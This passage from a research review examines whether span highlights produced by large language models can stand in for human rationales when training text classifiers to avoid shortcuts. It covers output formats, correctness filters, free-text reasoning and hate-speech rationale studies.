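*Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) compares three output formats: the model can repeat the text with tags around the marked words, copy out only the marked words, or give their positions. The paper found tagging the most consistent, while copying uses fewer tokens. But if a copied word occurs several times in the text, the output doesn't show which occurrence the model marked. Metzner and colleagues had the same problem with human highlights.

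#### A filter that removes useful exceptions

*LIME-LLM* kept a model's highlights only if the model had also predicted the correct class. *Learning to Explain* (2026) describes the same procedure. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) used a similar rule for sentiment, asking the model for highlights only after it answered correctly.

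The rule is sensible, since highlights that justify the wrong class would be misleading, but it may remove the texts most useful against shortcuts. Suppose a reviewer praises a film and mentions that other critics disliked it, and the language model labels the review negative because of that mention. The filter discards this review, although it's one of the few in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. A developer could send such texts to human annotators instead.

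#### Highlights and written reasoning

Language models can also write out their reasons. In *HARE* (2023), a language model produces step-by-step reasoning about whether a post is hateful, and another model trains on that reasoning and the label. Because this free-text rationale has no mask, a developer can't use it to compute a token loss, block out unmarked words or decide which words to vary. Ross and colleagues' mixed robustness results are a better guide to training on free-text rationales than the results for highlights.

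#### Do these marks reduce shortcuts?

*Towards Interpretable Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Model-extracted Rationales* (Nirmal, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a classifier trained on a language model's highlights. The researchers used a language model to extract rationales from social media posts and trained a hate-speech classifier with them. The classifier detected hate speech about as well as before. That suits their goal of making the classifier easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that the classifier relied less on shortcuts, since a classifier that uses shortcuts can still be accurate on ordinary posts.

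Joshi and colleagues' word-list marks did about as well as human ones on new sources, so marks don't have to be perfect to help. But when several people mark texts, they make different mistakes, and some cancel out when a developer merges their marks, while a single language model is likely to repeat its mistakes across the whole dataset. If it treats reported opinions or group names as evidence, it will mark them in thousands of texts, and a classifier trained on those marks would learn the shortcut.

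None of these studies planted a cue to test this. A researcher could test it by training two classifiers on Herrewijnen and colleagues' altered film reviews, one with a language model's marks and the other with human marks.
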